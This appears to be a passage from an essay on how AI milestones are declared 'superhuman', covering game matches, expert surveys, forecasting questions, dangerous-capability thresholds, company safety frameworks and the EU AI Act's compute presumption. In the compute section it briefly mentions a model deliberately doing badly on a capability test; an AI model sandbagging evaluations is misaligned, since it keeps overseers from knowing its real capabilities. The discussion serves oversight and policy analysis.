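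Katja Grace, the main author, was stricter about chess. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), she chose 2006, when the top program's rating first passed the highest human rating. Rybka was rated 2902, and Kasparov's record was 2851. She did not use 1997 because Deep Blue's win did not imply that it was more capable than Kasparov overall.

The two dates are inconsistent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov over the board, whereas Chinook had only drawn with Tinsley. Either Deep Blue was superhuman by 1997, or six draws and a forfeit were not enough to make Chinook superhuman in 1994.

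Grace explained that she used ratings for chess and direct play for checkers. Ratings would not have settled the checkers date anyway, because Tinsley was not on the American Checker Federation's rating list.

The table format probably contributed to the problem. AI Impacts used the same three rows for checkers, Go and StarCraft, and none of the rows fits a system "about level with the best". *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) describes the end of the same 21-year range as "high professional human level" in the summary and "superhuman" in the table. For Go, Grace used another method, inferring the date from how a later version of AlphaGo did against an earlier one. The series index, AI Impacts Wiki's *Range of human performance* (2022), is a short list of links with no common rule for dating.

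AI Impacts called its checkers data, which came mostly from Wikipedia, "somewhat unreliable". Anyone who reads the text will learn what happened, but a forecaster might copy only the table and miss this.

The chess date is also weak because it compares Rybka's rating from a Swedish list of chess programs with Kasparov's rating from games between people, and the two are not strictly comparable. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. At that rate, if the list was 100 points too high on the human scale, programs overtook people about two years later than Grace estimated.

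### What six draws show

A result is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. In London in 1992, Tinsley and Chinook drew 33 of their 39 games, or about 85%. Suppose that they would also draw 85% of the time in Boston, whether Chinook was slightly stronger or Tinsley was. Either way, the probability of six draws in a row is

0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38

The draws are equally likely in both cases, so they don't favour Chinook.

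The six draws are better evidence against a large gap between the players. If one player had been so much stronger that only 60% of games were draws, the probability of six in a row would have been 0.6⁶, or about 0.047. Six straight draws are therefore about eight times as likely if the players were near parity as if the gap was that large.

Suppose a forecaster had started with a 40% chance that Chinook was slightly stronger than Tinsley, a 40% chance that Tinsley was slightly stronger, a 10% chance that Chinook was far stronger, and a 10% chance that Tinsley was far stronger. After six draws, the chance that the two were close would rise from 80% to 97%, but the chance that Chinook was the better player would stay at 50%.

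The draws can raise a forecaster's estimate of Chinook a little if the forecaster starts with a lower opinion of it. Few people in 1994 thought that Chinook was far better than Tinsley, but some may have thought the reverse. A forecaster might start with a 20% chance that Tinsley was far stronger, a 40% chance that he was slightly stronger, and a 40% chance that Chinook was slightly stronger. The draws make a large lead for Tinsley unlikely, which raises the chance that Chinook was better from 40% to about 48%, but they can't raise it above 50%.

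These figures depend on how often unequal players draw. Don Lafferty drew 67 of his 70 games against Chinook in 1994 and 1995, although his rating was 87 points lower. If players of very different strength still drew 80% of their games, six draws would favour near-parity by only 1.4 to one.

### A record with six fields

The simplest way to avoid these mistakes is to use separate fields to record what happened and to leave out the word "superhuman". The table shows how this would work for three of the awards.

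| Field | Checkers, 1994 | Chess, 1997 | Shogi, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Man-Machine champion, by forfeit | None at stake | None |
| Games played | 6 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Opponent's standing | Best player alive, possibly ill | Reigning champion | No opponent |
| Conditions | Championship rules; the program's new openings were secret | Tournament time limits; no recent games to study; program changed between games | None stated |
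| Margin | 3–3, all draws | 3.5–2.5; from 145 points weaker to 320 stronger | No figure published |
| Later confirmation | 1996 tournament play; 2007 proof; no further test against Tinsley | 2004 to 2006, by other programs | 2017, 2–0 over the Meijin, by a newer program |

These fields put Chinook's title in one row and its six draws in another, so readers can't mistake the title for a winning margin. The shogi column would have shown immediately that the society's claim was not based on any games.

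The margin should include its uncertainty, which a bare score such as 3.5–2.5 omits. The confirmation field should name the system that provided the evidence, since a win by Hydra in 2005 is little evidence about Deep Blue in 1997.

The same fields work for benchmarks. "Games played" becomes the number of questions that people and the machine both answered, and "opponent's standing" becomes the qualifications of the people tested. Kevin Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines covers most of what belongs under "conditions". For a threshold classification, forecasters would enter "treated as High" in the title field and leave the confirmation field empty until somebody demonstrated the capability.

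### Interval dating

Forecasters still need dates, and they can record the start and end of an interval instead of a single date. The interval starts with the last match in which one of the best humans beat a leading program. It ends when there is enough evidence that machines were better.

| Game | Interval opens | Interval closes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | August 1992, Tinsley beats Chinook | 1996, Chinook's last tournament |
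| Chess | February 1996, Kasparov beats Deep Blue | 2006, end of a long run of computer wins |
| Shogi | March 2007, Watanabe beats Bonanza | May 2017, Ponanza beats the Meijin |

Both ends of each interval are approximate. One match is weak evidence that the human was still ahead, and a strict forecaster might end the chess interval around 2010, when Kramnik thought people no longer had a chance. The checkers interval also does not show whether Chinook ever became better than Tinsley had been.

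The shogi interval spans about ten years, mainly because the best professionals hardly played programs during that time, which is useful to record. Other evidence can narrow the interval. If Takizawa is right that programs had only reached the level of an average professional by 2010, it could start that year instead.

How much the choice of end date matters depends on the length of the range. AI Impacts puts checkers programs at beginner level around 1956. Ending the range in 1994 gives 38 years, and using the interval 1992 to 1996 gives 36 to 40, so the inconsistency over Chinook hardly affects the estimated speed. Someone who believed IBM's publicity and ended the range in 1962 would get six years and conclude that progress had been more than six times as fast.

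In chess, Grace starts from a rating of about 800 in 1957. Programs then had to gain 2,051 points to reach Kasparov's record. That is about 42 points a year if they reached it by 2006, or about 51 a year, 22% faster, if they reached it by 1997.

The effect is much larger when forecasters look only at the progress from professional level to the best in the world. Shogi programs took two years to get from the average professional to the top if we count the win over the retired Yonenaga, five if we accept the society's declaration, and seven if we wait for the win over the Meijin.

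These short periods matter in arguments about whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasted AI Impacts' finding that chess programs took about fifty years to cross the human range with the popular view that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to "overwhelming world champion" in six months. Those six months end with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. If the period ends instead in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie, it lasts about 20 months, which is still fast but more than three times as long.

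### Expert surveys

Forecasters often rely on surveys in which AI researchers predict when machines will reach certain milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about 39 tasks. A task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

This definition is about ability, so a forfeit would not satisfy it. Some of the milestones also set clear conditions. The StarCraft II milestone requires AI to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen", which would exclude the direct feed of game data that AlphaStar used. But it doesn't limit how fast the AI can give commands, which was the biggest dispute about AlphaStar. A program exactly as good as the best player would pass, so meeting the milestone would not by itself show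 that AI is superhuman.

The Go milestone is unusual because it restricts the machine more than the person. A program has to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo about 100 million, according to the survey's estimates. The milestone is a reasonable test of how efficiently a program learns, but someone who sees only a short label such as "Go" could think that machines had not yet beaten the best players.

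Feasibility is also hard to observe. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, which Rethink Priorities published in 2023, checked 32 milestones from an earlier version of the survey. It counted a milestone as met only if somebody had publicly achieved it. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within six years. That milestone counted as missed, so humans won by default, although the author thought it was missed mainly because no lab had seriously tried.

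The author first counted the StarCraft milestone as reached, then changed it after a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. The author also changed a milestone about explaining a program's moves from missed to reached. Together, these changes raised the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

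The StarCraft decision did not affect the score because, by the author's method, the experts had given that milestone a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast has an error of 0.25 whatever happens. The whole increase came from the other milestone, which the experts had given a 10% chance. Its error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 forecasts. If the experts had given StarCraft a 90% chance, changing that answer would have worsened their score by the same amount.

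Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored similar milestones and dated poker play good enough to win the World Series of Poker to 2019. The Rethink Priorities analysis also counted this milestone as reached. The milestone only requires playing "well enough to win" the tournament, so a program can meet it without entering. That makes sense because poker involves so much luck that a single tournament win would be poor evidence, but it leaves the scorer to decide what counts.

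### Prediction questions

Questions on forecasting platforms have the opposite problem. They usually depend on a public event, which is easy to check but may not show what the forecaster wants to know.

Metaculus asked when an AI system would score an impressive defeat of a professional at StarCraft II, and the question resolved to 24 January 2019. DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins that day, though the matches took place on 19 December 2018, according to DeepMind (2019). AlphaStar also lost to MaNa on the day of the announcement, in a live exhibition that was its only public game that day. The resolution was reasonable because the question asked only for an impressive win over a professional, but the loss makes the date a poor choice for a forecaster recording when AI play became superhuman.

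A 2025 survey with 421 respondents also included a question that depended on a label rather than directly on an ability. The question, in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), was whether OpenAI would report a model with a score of High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of the year. The median forecast was 30%. In May the organisers expected to resolve the question as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its categories.

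The question resolved as Yes, which is defensible because it asked what OpenAI would report, although OpenAI had described its biology classification as precautionary. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also concluded that forecasters had been wrong to doubt that models could meaningfully help non-experts create such threats, because GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". The classification doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 met it. A forecaster who gave Yes a 30% chance has a squared error of 0.49 if the answer is Yes and 0.09 if it is No, so the reading of one word can determine whether the forecast scores well or badly.

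Other writers kept the distinction between precaution and demonstration. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, described OpenAI as seeing a risk and taking "a precautionary approach". Writers of forecasting questions could also make this distinction. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) asks when OpenAI will first report that a system "has achieved" each level. It opened on 1 July 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI started treating ChatGPT agent as High, and its short wording does not settle whether a precautionary classification counts.

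A question's criteria can also be so easy to meet that a "yes" is nearly certain. Metaculus' *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030* stood at 98%, and one of the listed reasons was that a single AI victory is enough. If AI had only a 20% chance of winning each of 12 tournaments before the deadline, it would still have a 93% chance of winning at least one. The 98% forecast is therefore compatible with AI being weaker than the human pros for the whole period.

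Metaculus' own tournaments are a much better test. In the one that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared AI systems with professional forecasters, and 173 AI systems made forecasts on 297 scored questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reported that the professionals had won every comparison up to May, although the AI systems were steadily improving.

One widely followed question can resolve on a developer's word. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of a Metaculus question that requires one system to pass four tests, including assembling a model car. The question can resolve when a system demonstrates all four, when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could, or when a committee votes that it has met the criteria, whichever comes first. A developer's statement may be good evidence, but forecasters should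 record dates based on statements and dates based on demonstrations in separate columns.

### A better resolution rule

A question about whether a program is superhuman at a two-player game could use the following rule:

- The program plays 40 games, 20 against each of two of the three highest-rated active players. Everyone agrees on the number of games beforehand.
- It must score at least 24.5 points, with draws worth half a point.
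- Both sides play the full game under ordinary tournament rules, with the same view of the game and equivalent controls.
- The human players receive at least 20 recent games by the version they will face, and the developers don't change it during the series.
- Only completed games count. If a player withdraws, another eligible player can take over the remaining games.
- Titles, developers' statements and precautionary classifications do not count.
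- If nobody completes the series by the deadline, the question resolves as "untested" instead of No.

If half the games are draws, the required score is about two standard errors above an even result. A program as strong as its opponents would reach it about 3% of the time. A program 80 rating points stronger would reach it only about half the time, and one 200 points stronger would almost always reach it. The rule therefore misses some small advantages to avoid false claims. The number of games is fixed because a developer who could stop whenever the program was ahead would succeed much more often.

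The conditions should rule out unfair advantages without adding irrelevant obstacles. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, recorded their disagreement about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces their terms. The system had to exist before the contest, which kept it from training on the answers. Yudkowsky objected to a separate proposal that its code also be public beforehand. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" because a secret system could be just as capable.

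Even with these careful terms, traders disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano clarified that only the 2025 contest would count. It is better to settle such points before people place bets.

General statements about fairness are not enough either. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025*, a question about a cybersecurity test, allows any AI system without "unfair advantages over human baseliners". That is the right principle, but a judge also needs to know which advantages are unfair. Binksmith and colleagues were more specific about a programming test, accepting only a model's first attempt because software engineers can't normally see the hidden tests that would show which of several attempts had worked. This rule excluded OpenAI's o3 score of 71.7%, the best of five attempts. Epoch AI nevertheless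 listed that score as the state of the art at the time of the later forecasts.

Under the proposed rule, checkers in 1994, chess in 1997 and shogi in 2015 would all be "untested". Chess in 2006 would be too, because although programs had scored 26 points in the 36 games of the four main events since 2004, well above the required rate, they had done so mostly against players outside the top three. A rule this strict will sometimes miss a milestone that informed people are confident has been reached. For such cases, a question could have a separate answer, "inferred", which a panel would choose based on ratings and indirect results. The panel would publish its probability to distinguish its judgement from a match result.

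When a contest has a maximum score, a shared perfect score should count as a tie. Grace and colleagues' milestone for the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, requires only that AI do as well as the best human entrants, so a tie would meet it.

### Does the coding matter if the awards soon come true?

A forecaster might reply that the exact date matters little because machines usually become superhuman soon after somebody says they are. The first table gives some support for this. Demonstrations have followed seven of the 13 awards, if we count the olympiad award generously, and the median gap for those seven is about two years.

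Two years is also small compared with other sources of error in long-range forecasts, so moving Chinook's date from 1994 to 1996 would not noticeably improve them. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2060 in the survey a year earlier. The wording of the question mattered even more. People who named a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

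The two-year median underestimates the usual delay because it leaves out the six awards with no demonstration, including AlphaStar's, which is almost eight years old. We can't tell how large the error is, because DeepMind and OpenAI stopped holding matches and nobody has run the missing tests.

A later success does not show that an earlier declaration of superhuman ability was justified, because almost any such claim will eventually come true if machines keep improving.

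The objection is weakest for forecasts covering only a few years. A two-year error hardly matters over the 38-year history of checkers programs, but it is a large part of the time shogi programs took to go from average professional to top level. It can also change whether a forecaster appears well calibrated on a question with a one-year deadline.

Forecasting is itself one of the fields where AI was declared superhuman too early. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman AI forecasting bot" that it said did better than experienced human forecasters. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* reported that others strongly disputed the method behind this claim, and concluded that AI did not yet match experienced forecasters. Anyone who accepted the announcement would have had a reason to stop using human forecasters while they were still the better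 choice.

Filling in six fields takes a few minutes when the result is new, but decades later somebody has to dig out old tournament records, as Schaeffer did for Nealey.

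## What this means for dangerous-capability thresholds

A forecaster who can't tell whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold can write "untested" and wait for better evidence. A company about to release the model has to decide now whether to switch on safeguards, so it needs a different rule for handling doubt. The forecaster should record what is most probably true, but the company should keep expected harm low, which can mean switching on safeguards for a model that probably hasn't reached the threshold.

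### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose that a model that has reached the danger threshold would cause 100 units of harm if released without safeguards, and that safeguards have drawbacks equivalent to 5 units of harm whether or not the model needs them. If the chance that the model has reached the threshold is p, releasing it without safeguards causes 100p units of harm on average. Safeguards that prevent all of this harm are therefore worth using when p is above 5%.

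More generally, the break-even chance is

p* = C / (E × L)

where C is the cost of the safeguards, L is the harm from a missed crossing and E is the share of that harm the safeguards prevent. The answer depends heavily on these numbers:

| Harm from a missed crossing | Cost of safeguards | Share of harm prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
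| 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% | Never worth it |

Safeguards against cyberattacks may have relatively large downsides, because they also hinder people defending their systems. A pandemic could cause so much harm that even a small chance of one would justify biological safeguards.

With the first row's figures, a company should switch on the safeguards for a model that has a 10% chance of having reached the threshold, since they cost 5 and prevent an average loss of 10. But anyone who reports that the model has reached the threshold has a 90% chance of being wrong. If companies treat 20 such models as having reached it, all 20 decisions are sensible, but on average only two of the models will have done so. A historian who recorded 20 crossings would be wrong about roughly 18 of them.

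Mistaking "treated as reached" for "shown to be reached" can also make people less safe. If a company believes its last three models crossed the threshold and nothing bad happened, it may conclude the threshold was too cautious. It could then relax its safeguards just as it builds the first model that actually crosses it.

The calculation also shows how good a rule-out has to be. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of being over the threshold. The company uses a test that wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and correctly clears 80% of safe ones. If the test clears the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

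(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 5.1%

This is still just above the break-even chance of 5%. If the loss from a missed crossing were 1,000 instead of 100, the test would have to wrongly clear no more than about 1% of dangerous models.

Companies rarely give outsiders the numbers to do this calculation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The scores cover only these policies, so some companies may have worked out more precise limits in private.

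### Models that count as safe because nobody tested them properly

Under the opposite default, a model counts as safe until someone shows it is dangerous. This also awards a rating by default, because the model is rated safe without an adequate test.

Amazon's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, it requires no safeguards after an inconclusive test, even if the results are worrying. Of the 12 policies in the survey, seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, and nine covered when or how often to test. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had neither, so they would allow weak or late tests, though the companies may test well in practice.

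Meta has replaced its policy since that survey, and the new one combines both defaults. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, good performance on one test triggers others, rather than every model taking a fixed set. For example, Meta would typically test for cyber risks once a model reached some standard of coding ability. This avoids wasting effort on weak models, but if the first test underestimates a model, Meta may never run the more important one. A model with minor modifications also keeps the original's risk rating, even if the changes increase relevant capabilities.

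Meta is more cautious elsewhere. It can rate a model "moderate or lower" only if it judges that the model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe. That rating allows broad release without specific safeguards against these threats. It tests models before adding safeguards and tries to estimate the most harm they could do. It can also rate a model "critical", its highest level, because of a new catastrophic risk that it can't adequately measure or limit.

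Companies can also infer that a model is safe by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and that it had found Opus 5.5 to be below its higher thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for autonomy. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests. But a model that is weaker on most tests could still be stronger in a dangerous capability, and any mistake in assessing Opus 5.5 would carry over to Sonnet 5.5.

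METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI companies, has a similar exemption. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, the company can skip the regular six-month reassessment and does not have to give outside evaluators access. The exemption relies on the original assessment, so it should not apply when the original model was never properly tested.

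### The EU's presumption

The European Union has put a precautionary default into law. The AI Act gives developers extra duties if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. A model can enter this category by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total.

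The developer can try to rebut this. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will, and can include arguments that the model does not pose systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards to escape the category, because the category depends on the model's risks before safeguards.

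The law is clearer than most company policies about what triggers the default and who has to prove what. It is also explicit that the capabilities are presumed, so a forecaster would be wrong to record 10²⁵ operations as proof of them.

Training compute has some advantages as a trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, calls it the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before release. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. A model also can't hide its training compute by deliberately doing badly on a test. But the study warns that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain from extra computation while answering. It recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and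 reviewing the threshold regularly.

In December 2026 Anthropic released information that helps test the EU's limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

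The models may still fall under the EU's presumption even if they used less than 10²⁶ operations, because the EU's threshold is 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below Anthropic's figure but at five times the EU's threshold. Some models may have used less than 10²⁵, but the published statements don't establish that. Vladimir Nesov also pointed out, in a reply to backslashN, that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶.

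Anthropic's figure matters more for proposals to raise the limit. France and Germany wanted a higher limit to reduce the burden on local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The limit was still 10²⁵ in the Act's text of 27 July.

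If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10²⁶, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen outside the presumption, including some of the most capable models in the world. The Commission could still have designated them individually, but it would have had to make the case for each one itself. A simple tenfold increase would therefore have been a mistake.

Leaving the limit unchanged also causes problems. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. After three years, capabilities that used to take 10²⁵ operations take about 4 × 10²³, one twenty-seventh as many. If those capabilities were dangerous at the start, they probably still are, but the presumption no longer covers a model that reaches them with so few operations. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations, on the other hand, may be so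 far behind the best that it no longer meets the legal definition.

A rebuttal can help when a model above the limit is wrongly presumed dangerous, but not when a dangerous model falls below the limit, because its developer doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

Other measures of training have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between three versions of Claude Sonnet that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on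 Anthropic's capability index.

Regulators would also need enough staff to check rebuttals of the presumption. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 developers each submitted a detailed rebuttal, the unit would have about one person for each.

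### Objections to precautionary classification

**Companies may stop testing** if they plan to switch on the safeguards anyway, since they may see little reason to pay for a good test. But a good test can save money. In the example with a 10% chance of a crossing, safeguards on every model cost 5 per model. A perfect test would let the company limit them to the one model in ten that needed them, at an average cost of 0.5, so the test would be worth up to 4.5 per model.

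The company gets that saving only if it can remove the safeguards after a good result. If it never removes them, the test has no value to the company and the objection is correct. The objection also has some force in biology, where a conclusive test could cost more than it saved.

Assuming models are safe creates a worse incentive. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the company would bear only 4 of the 100 units of harm. Safeguards would then cost it more than its share of the harm, even if the model were certain to be dangerous. Under a policy that requires safeguards only after a demonstration of danger, the company would save money by not looking for one.

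A company that announces that its model might be too dangerous to release without special protection is also advertising how capable the model is. Safeguards cost money, so a company gains from a needless classification only if the publicity is worth more than the safeguards cost, which it might be for a company trying to attract investors. Regulators can reduce the temptation by requiring the company to publish its evidence alongside the classification, including any results that suggest the model is below the threshold.

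If 20 classifications go by without a disaster, the public and the company's own staff may ignore the 21st. Automatic filters would still run, but the people who fund and maintain them can tire of warnings too. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, since the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried an attack.

A company could reduce this problem by publishing a probability with each classification. If it gives each of 20 models a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and later evidence shows that two were, its estimates were accurate. If it gives all 20 the same alarming label without a probability, people will reasonably think it was wrong 18 times.

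**Temporary safeguards can become permanent.** Whoever approves removing a safeguard takes an obvious risk, while the drawbacks of keeping it are spread across many users. A company may therefore keep safeguards long after the chance of a crossing has fallen below the break-even point. This is the most serious of the four objections, because permanent safeguards also remove the incentive to test. Precaution is much easier to defend when a company has a realistic way to end it.

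### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report the evidence separately from the decision. An entry for an invented model might look like this:

- **Evidence:** 12 of 30 novices completed a laboratory task with the model's help, and 8 of 30 without it.
- **Estimate:** 15% chance that the model has reached the threshold.
- **Decision:** safeguards on, because the company acts at 5%.
- **Next review:** within six months.
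- **Condition for reversal:** a larger trial rules out an advantage of 10 percentage points or more.

The difference in this trial is 13 points, only slightly more than one standard error, so it does not demonstrate that the threshold was crossed. The 15% would be a rough judgement, but other experts could disagree with it and still accept the decision. Someone who put the figure at 8%, for example, would still want the safeguards.

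A review date would prevent a company from forgetting that a classification was provisional. METR's template requires a full reassessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The EU lets a developer challenge an individual designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

But safeguards should not end automatically when the review date arrives, because the model would then count as safe by default even if nobody had run a new test. The company should have to make a new decision, and the safeguards should stay on until it does. Rule-outs need review dates too, because, as Stelling and colleagues note, better software around a model and new methods of attack can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

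Outside evaluators can check whether the company's estimate follows from its evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Using several organisations is sensible because a single evaluator could make the same mistake as the company or depend too much on its cooperation.

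Giving outside evaluators access to a company's evidence doesn't make that evidence public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark the conclusions that rely on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust. Evaluators are therefore most useful when they publish their own probability estimates and are free to say that they disagree with the company.

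Conditions for reversal are the most important remedy and the hardest to write. Outsiders can't check a company's promise to remove safeguards "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording in most policies, and also found companies weakening commitments without a clear explanation. If a company published its conditions in advance, outsiders could at least see when it weakened them.

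The condition also has to be possible to meet. In the invented entry, the company must rule out an advantage of 10 points. Suppose the model doesn't help, so 30% of novices complete the task with or without it. With 170 people in each group, the trial would have only about a 50% chance of meeting the condition, because the aided group would often look slightly better by chance. Raising that chance to 84% would take about 380 people per group. If a company can't afford a trial of that size and has no better test, it should say so and plan to keep the safeguards for as long as the model is in use.
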